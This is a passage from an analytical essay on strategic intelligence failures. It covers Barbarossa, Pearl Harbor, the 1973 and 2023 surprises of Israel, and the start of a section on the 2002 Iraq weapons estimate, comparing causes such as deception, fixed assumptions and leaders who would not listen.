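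Like Stalin, British intelligence expected a German ultimatum. According to Gorodetsky, it read the German deployment as pressure before negotiations, and it and Churchill did not fully grasp until the end of May how likely a German-Soviet war was. Some British officials still believed the ultimatum theory even after decoded German messages had revealed orders for war. So a sensible analyst in April could have thought an ultimatum quite likely.

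### Whether Stalin was deceived or would not listen

Historians disagree about where Stalin's false belief came from. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that a German deception campaign produced the surprise. According to a notice in *Book Reviews*, Whaley offered this as an alternative to blaming inept Soviet intelligence or Stalin's refusal to heed the warnings he received.

Joseph Caddell, in a 2004 primer that Psywarrior's *Deception and Disinformation* cites, calls deception that aims only to confuse "ambiguity deception". On Whaley's reading, the Germans instead replaced Stalin's uncertainty with a confident false belief. The ultimatum story explained everything they could not hide. Once Stalin accepted it, he would take another hundred tanks at the border as a sign that Hitler was going to demand more.

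Stalin received good intelligence from one service and badly distorted intelligence from another. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the secret police, had agents who reported on the German plans right up to the attack. But Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views. In June he estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain, which made Hitler look at least as busy with Britain as with Russia. The true number in the east was 154, without counting Germany's allies. This evidence comes from Murphy and Steury themselves, and it complicates their conclusion that the Soviet services did their job and that Stalin alone was responsible for ignoring them.

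Golikov had reason to be careful. His predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth and was dismissed in 1940. He was executed in October 1941. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled that anyone who said outright that Stalin was mistaken might be "taken to have coffee with Beria", the head of the secret police. People have suspected that Vladimir Putin's advisers were similarly reluctant to speak up before he invaded Ukraine in 2022.

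Gorodetsky traces the distortion to Stalin's policy of appeasing Hitler. Stalin expected a peace conference by 1942, at which a weakened Britain would accept his new borders. Officials who collected and analysed intelligence knew this, and it began to influence their judgments.

These accounts are more compatible than the disputes between them suggest. The British mistake supports Whaley's account, or at least shows that people other than frightened Soviet officials could find the ultimatum plausible. But German deception is a poor explanation for Stalin's certainty in the final days, when the evidence had changed and several of his own people told him so. Murphy and Gorodetsky explain that certainty more convincingly.

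### What the file contained on 21 June

Both theories predicted a huge German army on the border, so counting more divisions could not show which was right. They differed over what German diplomats would do, because a government that wants concessions has to say what they are and has good reason to negotiate.

The Germans were refusing to talk. By 18 June they had evaded a request from the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to visit Berlin. On 21 June the Soviet embassy there tried all day to reach the German foreign minister, who had left the city to avoid it. His deputy had written in his diary that the main worry was that Stalin might make "some kind of generous gesture" and upset the plan.

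Other signs were practical. All 25 German ships in the port of Riga prepared to leave without finishing loading or unloading. German soldiers were taking down their own barbed wire. At seven that evening, an informant inside the German embassy in Moscow reported that staff had orders to move into the building and that everyone there expected war that night. Then a German soldier crossed the border and said the attack would begin within hours.

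Someone who had this file and was not afraid could have concluded from it alone that an invasion within days was much more likely than an ultimatum. They needed to ask what the Germans would be doing if they really wanted a deal, the kind of question Jervis complains that analysts neglect. Even Stalin's ambassador in Berlin, who knew what the Kremlin wanted to hear, was now reporting signs of an imminent invasion, but Stalin decided that British agents had fooled the ambassador.

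Fear also shaped Stalin's response to the evidence. He thought that German generals might want a war that Hitler did not, and that any Soviet move could give them a pretext. So he let the ships leave Riga, kept Soviet aircraft at least six miles from the border and would not let his troops take up combat positions. When Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, told him about the deserter, he asked whether German generals had sent the man to provoke a conflict. He eventually approved a cautious alert, which reached many units too late.

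Fear of provoking an attack can be reasonable, and Sudmark's minister faces the same worry when he considers calling up reserves. But Stalin could have taken some precautions without threatening anyone, such as dispersing and hiding his aircraft. He had only recently agreed to start camouflaging airfields, and the Germans destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. According to Warfare History Network, Stalin at first insisted that rogue German generals had staged the attack as a provocation, and he refused to order a counterattack until he heard officially from Berlin, whose declaration of war arrived four hours later.

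Barbarossa was therefore mainly a policy failure, though Golikov's reports were also an intelligence failure. A perfect analyst in Golikov's job would have corrected the count of divisions, but this would probably have annoyed Stalin, who already had accurate reports from Fitin's agents and did not believe them.

### What Washington could and could not read

American analysts broke Japan's main diplomatic code, which they called PURPLE, in the summer of 1940, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. By late November 1941, translations from the programme, named MAGIC, had left senior officials in little doubt that war was close. The intercepted messages became much more hostile after 26 November, when the United States answered Japan's latest proposals.

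But Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, finds no Japanese naval or military information in the diplomatic messages. Some messages asked consulates and agents about American ships. In September, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report which part of Pearl Harbor each warship was in. This was the closest the diplomatic traffic came to signalling the attack, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Panama, Manila and ports on the American West Coast, so the request could look like ordinary spying.

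The Japanese navy sent its plans for the fleet in codes, chiefly JN-25, that the Americans could not read in time. Traffic analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines worked well without the texts, and tracked in considerable detail the Japanese forces gathering to invade south-east Asia. But they lost track of the carriers, partly because the Japanese changed their call signs and their way of addressing messages on 1 November. On 26 November, the last day anyone heard the carriers, the station in the Philippines reported, wrongly, that all the carriers of the two main fleets were still in home waters.

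### The war warning and the morning of the attack

Washington sent its Pacific commanders warnings on 24, 27 and 29 November that drew at least partly on the diplomatic messages. The navy opened its message of 27 November by telling them to treat it as a war warning. It said that Japan would probably make an aggressive move within days, and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii.

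This forecast was accurate but incomplete. Japan attacked the Philippines, Thailand and Malaya within hours of attacking Pearl Harbor. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the small Asiatic Fleet from Manila, wrote in his diary on 7 December that war was probably very close. The next day he noted that the attack had been no surprise "by a matter of 18 hours". American analysts had correctly predicted where Japan would invade, but they had not asked persistently enough where else its carriers might go.

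Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, thought the warning was about the western Pacific. He did not receive the diplomatic messages, because Washington shared them with only a few people to protect the source. Parker thinks they would have been of little practical use to him, since they contained nothing about the fleet. General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

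The last chance came on the morning of the attack. Shortly after seven, two army privates at a radar station on the north coast of Oahu detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away and telephoned the information centre. The lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California and told them not to worry. The operators had never seen so large an echo, and only a dozen bombers were on their way, so a few questions about numbers might have exposed the mistake. The attack began less than an hour after the first contact, which left too little time to get the battleships out to sea but enough to man the guns and get some fighters into the air.

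### Wohlstetter's explanation and the missing signal

The radar contact is a good example of what Roberta Wohlstetter meant by a signal lost in the noise. Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, the publisher's summary of her book, describes evidence that was spread across several agencies and that nobody at the centre had put together. Some of it was lost among signs that Japan would move south or attack Siberia, while bureaucracy delayed other pieces and secrecy rules kept still others from being passed on.

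In his foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling put more weight on what officials expected. He worried about "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". He also thought people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints a passage that also lists procrastination, disagreement, the enemy's inventiveness and bad luck as causes. This theory is broader than signals and noise, and it fits the lieutenant at the information centre just as well.

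Levite objected that the most important piece of evidence was missing. Parker supports him on the main point and is certain that the naval communications intelligence available to officials did not indicate an attack on Pearl Harbor. Nobody could have inferred from the evidence in Washington that six carriers were north of Hawaii.

The Americans had, in a sense, collected the missing evidence, but they could not read it. Between early September and 4 December their stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages. When the US Navy decoded some of these in 1945 and 1946, it found that the carrier force had practised firing torpedoes at anchored battleships, refuelled at sea and loaded extra oil on deck. None of the messages that Parker describes names Pearl Harbor as the target, but a force that had trained to sink anchored ships and carried enough fuel for a very long voyage had few plausible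 destinations.

Parker thinks the navy might have avoided the disaster if it had assigned its codebreakers to naval messages instead of diplomatic ones. Two-thirds of its officer codebreakers were in Washington, where they spent most of their effort on diplomatic traffic. He is probably right that this was the most useful change anyone could have made. A good analyst could have argued for it in the summer of 1941, since it was already clear that the diplomats' messages would not reveal where the fleet was. It is unclear whether the codebreakers would have succeeded by December.

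Better codebreaking would also have given analysts more noise to sort through. Parker reprints 72 intercepted naval messages, chosen with hindsight, or about one in every 370 intercepted. An analyst in November 1941 would have had to pick them out from thousands of reports about tankers, repairs and port visits. Wohlstetter's theory may therefore describe the Americans' actual problem less accurately than the one they would have had with better codebreaking.

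### What the silence of the carriers could tell

The Japanese carriers had stopped using their radios, a clue in the evidence that almost everyone misread. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of what a navy analyst could have inferred from this silence.

Blum and Paté-Cornell divided the Pacific into large triangles and gave each a probability of containing the carriers. From 27 November, their model moves the carriers every half-day towards one of six possible targets, then adjusts all the probabilities for another half-day of silence. They based the starting figures on documents of the time and put the chance that the target was Oahu at 6.2 per cent. This rose to 9.5 per cent once they accounted for the breakdown in negotiations and reports of new Japanese task forces. Manila Bay, in the Philippines, was at 85.5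 per cent.

Each silent half-day then changes these figures, making an imminent attack on Manila less likely and a long voyage to Oahu a little more likely. In the model, the chance of silence in any half-day is 80 per cent if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the open ocean, and 50 per cent if they were close to a target such as Manila. Because silence was equally probable in home waters and in mid-ocean, it could not show whether the carriers had sailed. Intelligence staff in the Pacific nevertheless reported that nothing indicated the fleet had left home, as if the lack of evidence for a move showed that the carriers had stayed there.

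On 6 December the model still puts the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at only 2.5 per cent, yet it recommends an alert as early as 2 December. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that an unwarned attack on Oahu would be 100,000 times as harmful as an alert, so even a tiny chance of attack justifies one. They admit that no document supports this ratio and that it rests on their own sense of history. If an attack were only 100 times as harmful, an alert would be justified only above a probability of about 1 per cent, and the decision would be much closer. At their ratio, the fleet would spend much of any tense year on alert and lose some of its training.

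The probabilities are more useful than the recommendation, though they too depend on assumptions about how often silent carriers would be in each place. They suggest an excellent reasoner with the same file would still have expected the carriers to go to Manila, but would also have told Kimmel that nobody had known where the carriers were since 26 November and that Oahu was a real possibility.

Local commanders had already considered a surprise attack. In March 1941 General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who were responsible for Hawaii's air defence, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive "with no prior warning from our intelligence service". In August Martin added that a successful defence would require finding the carriers before they launched their aircraft. He lacked the long-range bombers he thought he needed for this. But running the radar all day, keeping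 gun crews ready and spreading out the aircraft would have taken fairly few resources, and even a small chance of attack justified these precautions.

### The causes compared

Taken together, the two cases support most of the six causes of failure, but in very different proportions.

| Cause | Barbarossa | Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or ambiguous evidence | Important until May, much less so by 21 June | The main cause: nobody could read the naval messages in time |
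| Deception | Important: the ultimatum story | Some: the carriers' radio silence and false broadcasts from Tokyo |
| An opponent who has not yet decided | No: Hitler had signed the order in December 1940 | Hardly: the fleet sailed in November, though Tokyo could still recall it |
| Errors of inference | Important: Stalin assumed that Hitler reasoned as he did | Some: analysts treated silence as a sign that the carriers were in port |
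| Organisational barriers | Important: Golikov altered reports to suit Stalin | Some: reports travelled slowly and few people saw the diplomatic messages |
| Leaders who do not listen | The main cause | Some: commanders in Hawaii prepared for war elsewhere and for sabotage |

Better reasoning would have improved the judgment about Barbarossa more than the one about Pearl Harbor. It could have turned "probably an ultimatum" into "probably an invasion this week", but Stalin was much less likely than Kimmel to accept a better assessment. Kimmel might well have acted on one, but the best assessment available to him would have put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at a few per cent. A stronger warning required reading the Japanese naval code, which his successor's codebreakers could partly read six months later, at Midway.

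## Whether a fixed assumption explains Israel's surprises of 1973 and 2023

Israel had far better evidence before its two great surprises than the Americans had before Pearl Harbor. In 1973 it could see the Egyptian and Syrian armies massing on its borders, and it had a spy close to the Egyptian president. When Hamas attacked in 2023, Israel had already had a detailed version of the plan for more than a year. The usual explanation is that a fixed assumption led senior officers to dismiss the evidence.

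### The assumption and where it came from

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since the 1967 war. Syrian troops attacked the Golan Heights at the same time. Israel won the war, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. The government asked a commission led by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, to find out why the attack had come as a surprise.

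The Agranat Commission (1974) blamed military intelligence above all for holding on to what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked too.

The first part came from a good source. According to *Israel's Wars, 1947-1993*, the conception was based on documents that a close aide of President Anwar Sadat gave to Mossad. The aide was Ashraf Marwan, and his documents were accurate when he supplied them. Egypt's leaders did think they needed long-range aircraft or missiles before they could fight, and they hoped to get them from the Soviet bloc. The conception also seemed to have worked, because Egypt had threatened war several times without attacking.

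In 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had, seizing part of Sinai under the cover of improved air defences and then relying on diplomacy to recover the rest. This new strategy meant he no longer needed the bombers. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, later claimed that he had passed on information about the change, but Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Either way, Ze'ira's analysts continued to treat the missing bombers as evidence that Egypt would stay at peace.

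The second part of the conception was true, since Syria did not attack alone. But because analysts wrongly believed that Egypt would not attack, they concluded that Syria would not either, so they needed a peaceful explanation for the Syrian tanks as well.

Israeli leaders had at least considered the danger. In a discussion described in the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the chief of staff, David Elazar, brought up a combined Egyptian and Syrian attack. He said it had "a low probability, but it is a possibility".

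### The alarm of May 1973

Sadat threatened war again in the spring of 1973. Elazar put the army on an expensive alert, although his intelligence officers thought war unlikely. No attack came, which strengthened the conception and, as Betts noted, weakened Elazar's position in October.

The alarm may not have been false. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a collection of essays and documents, describes negotiations that had "seemingly averted an Egyptian attack in May". If Sadat did postpone an attack, the people who had worried were wrong only about when he would attack, as were some of the informants Stalin came to distrust when the dates they gave passed without an invasion.

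At least one analyst still thought war likely after the quiet spring, which had not changed Sadat's reasons for fighting. On 31 May 1973 Roger Merrick, who covered Egypt at the State Department's intelligence bureau, wrote that war between Egypt and Israel by autumn was a "better than even bet". According to the National Security Archive (2013), which published his memorandum, Merrick reasoned that Sadat had tried diplomacy and got nothing. A war might force the great powers to intervene and help him recover Sinai, even if he gained little on the battlefield.

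American analysts came close to Merrick's view in a national estimate written that same month. They judged that if Egypt went to war, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". They had the right explanation of the war four months before it began, but by October they had stopped using it.

### The last two weeks

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, a country officially at war with Israel, flew secretly to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv (Brookings' *Enigma*). He warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Egypt and Syria were planning to attack. The CIA's sources were more specific. One reported in mid-September that the two armies would move forces under the guise of training. Another, on 29 September, described a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front, and said brigade commanders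 already had their orders.

Egypt then began a large exercise beside the canal. According to Ynet, Elazar later told the Agranat Commission that he had not worried because military intelligence was certain it was a drill. Egypt had held such drills before, and intelligence officers had told Meir what this one would include. The CIA's historians still call that reading of the evidence reasonable.

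It was less reasonable than it looked. The Commission pointed out that the forces along both fronts were larger than ever before and faced the front lines in a new way. Norland's bridging equipment was the same kind of clue. Intelligence officers in Israel's navy and its Northern Command noticed such differences and concluded that the Egyptians and Syrians were preparing for war, but they had little influence on the official judgment. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

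On the night of 4 October, Israel intercepted messages showing that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. An exercise would not explain their departure, and Ze'ira later testified that the news had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. The Commission found that his branch began to lose confidence the next morning. The branch's summary still called war a "low probability" and even "lower than low".

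### The listening devices and the spy

Ze'ira had promised the army that he would always warn it of an all-out war early enough to call up the reserves. He told the Commission that he had insurance in case his analysts were wrong. That insurance included the "special means", reportedly battery-powered devices that Israel had hidden in Egypt to listen to sensitive communications.

Much about these devices remains secret, and people have argued over them for decades. Ze'ira's critics say that he refused to turn them on early enough because using them put them at risk and he did not expect war. The devices finally ran a few days before the attack, but only for a few hours, and they picked up nothing special. Ze'ira denies that he held them back. If his critics are right, the devices were useless as insurance against his analysts being wrong, because he would use them only once he already suspected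 that they were.

The silence of the listening devices also misled anyone who thought they had been on all along. Suppose a minister puts the chance of war at 20 per cent. If the devices had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an attack and never gave a false alarm, their silence should lower his estimate to about 5 per cent. If they had run so briefly that their chance of detecting it was only 10 per cent, his estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

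In the end the warning came from Marwan, who met Zamir in London on the night of 5 October and told him that war would begin the next day. At about 4.30 in the morning Ze'ira told the army that the attack would start at 18.00, but it started at about 14.00. Meir ordered a full mobilisation, but nine and a half hours was too short for the army to call up its reserves in an orderly way, and the error about the time disrupted its deployment along the canal.

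*Israel's Wars* claims that Marwan had become a double agent and that Sadat sent him to London to mislead Zamir about the time of the attack. Israeli intelligence officers who held key posts during the war still believe he was genuine, and the evidence seems to favour them. His warning persuaded a doubtful government to mobilise, and Sadat would have gained more if Marwan had said nothing. Marwan could have given the wrong hour honestly if his information was slightly out of date.

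### What the two inquiries found

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure: the conception, Ze'ira's promise of a warning, and his branch's misreading of many reports in the last days. It recommended removing Ze'ira, his head of research Arieh Shalev, and Elazar. But it found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had acted reasonably in following his advisers, and praised Meir for deciding to mobilise.

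Some of the Commission's criticism of the army had little to do with the conception. It thought Elazar should have asked for a partial call-up at the start of the week, and for a large one by 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. The army had relied so heavily on Ze'ira's promise that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts without the reserves. Israel would have suffered less from a wrong estimate if the army had prepared for that possibility.

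American intelligence finished its own post-mortem in December 1973. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, summarises it largely from memory. He was partly responsible for the programme and defends it, but he criticises the analysts. They had plenty of evidence of a coming attack but rejected it because they reasoned that an attack would end in disaster for the Arabs, that any rational leader could see this, and that Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, were rational.

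This was mirror imaging, and it rested partly on a mistaken military judgment. A joint CIA and DIA study had stated in July that the Egyptian army could not cross the canal in force. Shryock adds that earlier false alarms had made the analysts less receptive to new warnings. He could not explain why they forgot what Merrick had written in the spring, and calls this the biggest mystery.

The American error suggests that the conception was one version of a broader belief that Sadat would not fight unless he could win militarily. The Israelis thought he was waiting for bombers, while the Americans thought he would not start a war he was bound to lose. Bar (2025), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, writes in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* that the Americans also accepted Israel's judgment about the exercise and repeated it back to the Israelis, who took it as confirmation.

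The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* calls the Commission's focus on the conception a mistake, and points to a diplomatic plan that Meir and Henry Kissinger pursued once the fighting began. The plan assumed that Israel would quickly stop the invaders and then gain new ground. That assumption helps explain why leaders accepted a small risk of war so calmly. But the conception, unlike the plan, explains why intelligence officers called the risk "lower than low" after the Soviet families had left.

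### What Israel knew about Hamas's plan

Fifty years and a day after that war began, gunmen led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. According to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, the army later counted about 5,500 attackers, who crossed through 114 breaches in the border fence under a barrage of 3,889 rockets.

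Israel had known of a plan for such an attack since at least 2018, when Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, obtained a version and did not consider it a realistic threat (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2022 military intelligence obtained a more detailed version, which the army called "Jericho Wall". It described an assault on the army's Gaza Division and on nearby bases and communities.

Most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described the kind of force Hamas hoped to build, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. The army's Southern Command had prepared for a surprise raid by several dozen fighters at six to eight points on the border. In November 2022 it devoted one page of a 60-page document to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

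Officers also failed to tell one another about the plan. Herzi Halevi, who had run both military intelligence and Southern Command before becoming chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of Jericho Wall after the attack. Some of the officers who reviewed it in the final year did not know that Israel had first found its core in 2018. People familiar with the inquiry told Ynet that if commanders had known how long Hamas had been developing the plan, Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border and got them.

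The officers' reading had some support. Hamas went five years without using the plan. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who wrote it, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to destroy Hamas. So a well-informed spy could have reported that even the plan's author opposed it. Hamas had removed Saad from his post after he disagreed with Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza.

But Hamas was preparing an attack during the quiet years. The German broadcaster DW reports that Hamas considered carrying out the plan in May 2021, without Israeli military intelligence knowing. Investigators later found that it had come close at least twice in 2022 and 2023. According to the army's chronology, reported by Israel365 News, Hamas decided on a large attack in April 2022, was 85 per cent ready by September, and in May 2023 chose 7 October as the date. Israel took Hamas's delays as a sign of restraint,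 much as it had taken Sadat's.

### The people who believed the plan

Every wrong judgment contains a false assumption, so blaming a fixed assumption may mean only that people were wrong. The explanation is more convincing if people who saw the same evidence without sharing the assumption reached a better answer, as naval intelligence and Merrick did in 1973. The best example from 2023 is an Israeli sergeant, known publicly as V, in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications.

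*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email V sent to senior intelligence officers in the last weeks before the attack. V had studied Hamas's training and argued that its fighters had rehearsed the attack and could carry it out when ordered. V wrote that the plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel had replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

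It is unclear how many people shared V.'s view. Hanauer and Connell, in a study for an American defence research institute, say that many junior analysts and border sentries correctly warned of a large attack. But testimony to the army's inquiry into Jericho Wall mentions only two or three junior non-commissioned officers who insisted that Hamas could act on the plan. A sentry who reported unusual training near the fence may not have known about the plan. How seriously commanders should have taken the warnings also depends on how many false alarms junior staff had raised.

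V's argument deserved attention regardless of the sergeant's record, because it used evidence that should have distinguished the two theories. Hamas could have written an ambitious plan to impress its supporters or guide its recruiting, but repeated practice at taking over bases and villages was stronger evidence that it meant to carry out the plan.

### The last night and the army's inquiries

On the night of 6 October 2023 Israeli intelligence detected five signs of unusual Hamas activity, according to Israel365 News. The offices of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence minister learned of developments during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake either minister. At three in the morning the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, held an assessment by telephone. Finkelman repeated two mistaken assumptions about why Hamas had raised its alert, according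 to a report by the journalist Ronen Bergman cited by Ynet. The attack began at 6.29 that morning.

The Israeli army published a summary of its own inquiries in February 2025. PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas* reports that a central misconception was that Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025) quotes the army's finding of a "broad failure in intelligence gathering and research". Officers had also thought rockets were the main threat from Gaza and had concentrated intelligence on them. Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* adds that Hamas encouraged these beliefs by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared the attack.

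A separate inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall, led by the retired general Roni Numa, was still unfinished in July 2026, when the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed summarised its early conclusions. According to the summary, the belief that Hamas would not dare to attack had lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of military intelligence. It also said that Israel had enough information but officers interpreted it badly.

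These inquiries are limited because the army was investigating itself. Numa's mandate does not cover politicians, and by the time Hanauer and Connell wrote, Netanyahu had refused to set up an independent commission like Agranat's. Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than analysts. They argue that Netanyahu and senior officials treated Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank as more urgent and moved intelligence resources away from Gaza.

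They call this a failure of leadership and "not entirely an intelligence failure". But the leaders they blame include the heads of intelligence, who rejected their own analysts' warnings. As far as the published evidence shows, the official assessment that reached the government was that Hamas did not want a major war. By the definitions used here, 2023 was therefore mainly an intelligence failure, though political priorities contributed.

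### Whether technology contributed

Critics often say that Israel relied too much on machines. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the army's own findings and says the Agranat Commission did not identify this problem in 1973. The criticism combines two claims that need different evidence.

Fox News reports that the army reduced its troops at the border partly because it trusted the barrier. Hamas had improved its ability to hit observation systems with rockets and explosive drones, and to breach the barrier. These two changes explain why a few thousand attackers could overrun the area so quickly, but not why commanders expected no attack.

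The other claim is about analysis. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* reports that Numa said at a public event he was shocked to find "very serious people" who thought that speech-to-text software could replace soldiers who listened to Hamas's communications. An experienced Arabic speaker can notice a nervous voice or an odd choice of words that a transcript may lose. But Numa gave no example of the software spoiling a message, and he spoke before his inquiry had finished.

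Automation is also a poor explanation for the central mistake. Israel already had the plan, and V had read the evidence correctly. Senior officers judged that Hamas would not attack, over the objections of people who knew the material well. Better transcripts would probably have strengthened V's case, but V would still have had to persuade superiors.

### What fifty years of reform achieved

After 1973 Israel tried to prevent another such failure. The Agranat Commission found that military intelligence alone produced national assessments, so it proposed that other agencies build up their own research staffs. Military intelligence created a unit to argue against its assessments, the Review Department, better known as the devil's advocate. From the mid-1980s the unit's head reported directly to the head of military intelligence.

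Bar thinks the competition between agencies improved their assessments, although they were partly competing for politicians' attention. The competition did not prevent the opposite of the 1973 mistake. When Sadat flew to Israel in 1977 to begin making peace, military intelligence still thought his visit might be a deception.

The unit still existed in 2023. Early that year the head of military intelligence introduced a book about the unit by declaring that the army had absorbed the lessons of 1973. In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to challenge the belief that Hamas wanted a long-term arrangement with Israel. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want to escalate.

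The red teams disagreed too little, which is a different problem from the one Betts had worried about, that leaders would discount a devil's advocate. The red teams may have been unlucky, since the evidence they saw might have made restraint look likely. But people from the same organisation who read the same reports may well share its assumptions. V disagreed without being told to, and a better procedure would have put V's evidence in front of Halevi.

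Competition between Israel's intelligence agencies had also weakened on Gaza. Hanauer and Connell found that Mossad and Shin Bet contributed little analysis of threats from there, so military intelligence again had a near-monopoly. Shin Bet, too, had seen the plan in 2018 and dismissed it.

Betts can fairly claim that the 2023 surprise supports his view. Reforms decayed, one error replaced another, and the service that had studied its own failure most closely suffered a similar one. But Betts never claimed that the reforms achieved nothing, and two disasters cannot show that. The devil's advocate may have corrected dozens of assessments between 1973 and 2023, and few people outside the service would know.

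The failures of 2023 were nevertheless easier to avoid than those of 1973. Calling up the reserves in 1973 would have disrupted the whole country, and Israel had just paid for an alarm that seemed false. In 2023 Halevi's subordinates could easily have told him about Jericho Wall. The army could have sent a few more companies to the border without a national mobilisation, and even an officer who thought the plan unlikely to be carried out could have justified sending them.

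Different assumptions led to the two disasters, but officers protected them in the same way. They interpreted each new sign to fit what they already believed, and they had not decided in advance what would change their minds. In 1973 they could have agreed that a departure of Soviet families would be inconsistent with an exercise. In 2023 they could have agreed to stop treating Jericho Wall as just an aspiration once Hamas had rehearsed it. These rules would have forced senior officers to reconsider before the last night, though they would not have guaranteed a warning.

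## Whether better analysis would have got Iraq's weapons programmes right

In 1973 and 2023 Israeli intelligence dismissed attacks that were coming. In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite error and reported weapons that Iraq no longer had. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no nuclear weapons programme and no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Almost everyone who has studied the case agrees that analysts made serious mistakes, but they disagree about whether avoiding them would have changed the conclusion.

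### What the estimate claimed

In September 2002, while Congress was debating a war, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a national estimate of Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. Within weeks they produced *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (National Intelligence Council, 2002). King (2003) reprinted the declassified parts in *Key Judgments* to defend President Bush. They include confidence levels for the main claims. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel that Bush appointed, compares the claims with what searchers later found.

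| Claim | Confidence | Recorded dissent | Found after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 tons | High that it has some | None | No substantial stocks |
| Iraq has biological weapons, and mobile plants to make them | High that it has some | None | No stocks or mobile plants |
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | State Department; Energy Department on one item of evidence | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
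| Iraq is developing drones, probably to spread biological agents | Not listed | Air Force | Wrong |
| Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's range limit | High | None | Correct |

The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of these programmes and had little information on the size of the chemical stockpile. They also did not make clear how confident they were on the nuclear question. In their list, they expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear work, but the Commission reads the estimate as expressing only moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted the programme.

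The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but found the evidence "inadequate" to show that he had a coherent programme to get them. It refused to guess when he might have a weapon. The US air force thought Iraq's new drone was probably meant mainly for reconnaissance because it was so small.

Analysts were confident despite thin information largely because of Iraq's history. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one, and had hidden a large programme from them. Jervis thinks they took this lesson too far and became too ready to see hidden weapons. But as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear programme.

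### The aluminium tubes

That judgment began to change in March 2001, when the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as the rotors of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for a bomb, or as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

A CIA analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry quickly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. His superiors told policymakers before other agencies had examined the tubes, which made it hard for the CIA to back down. The army's experts on conventional weapons supported him by saying the tubes were poor choices for rockets, but they had missed the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied.

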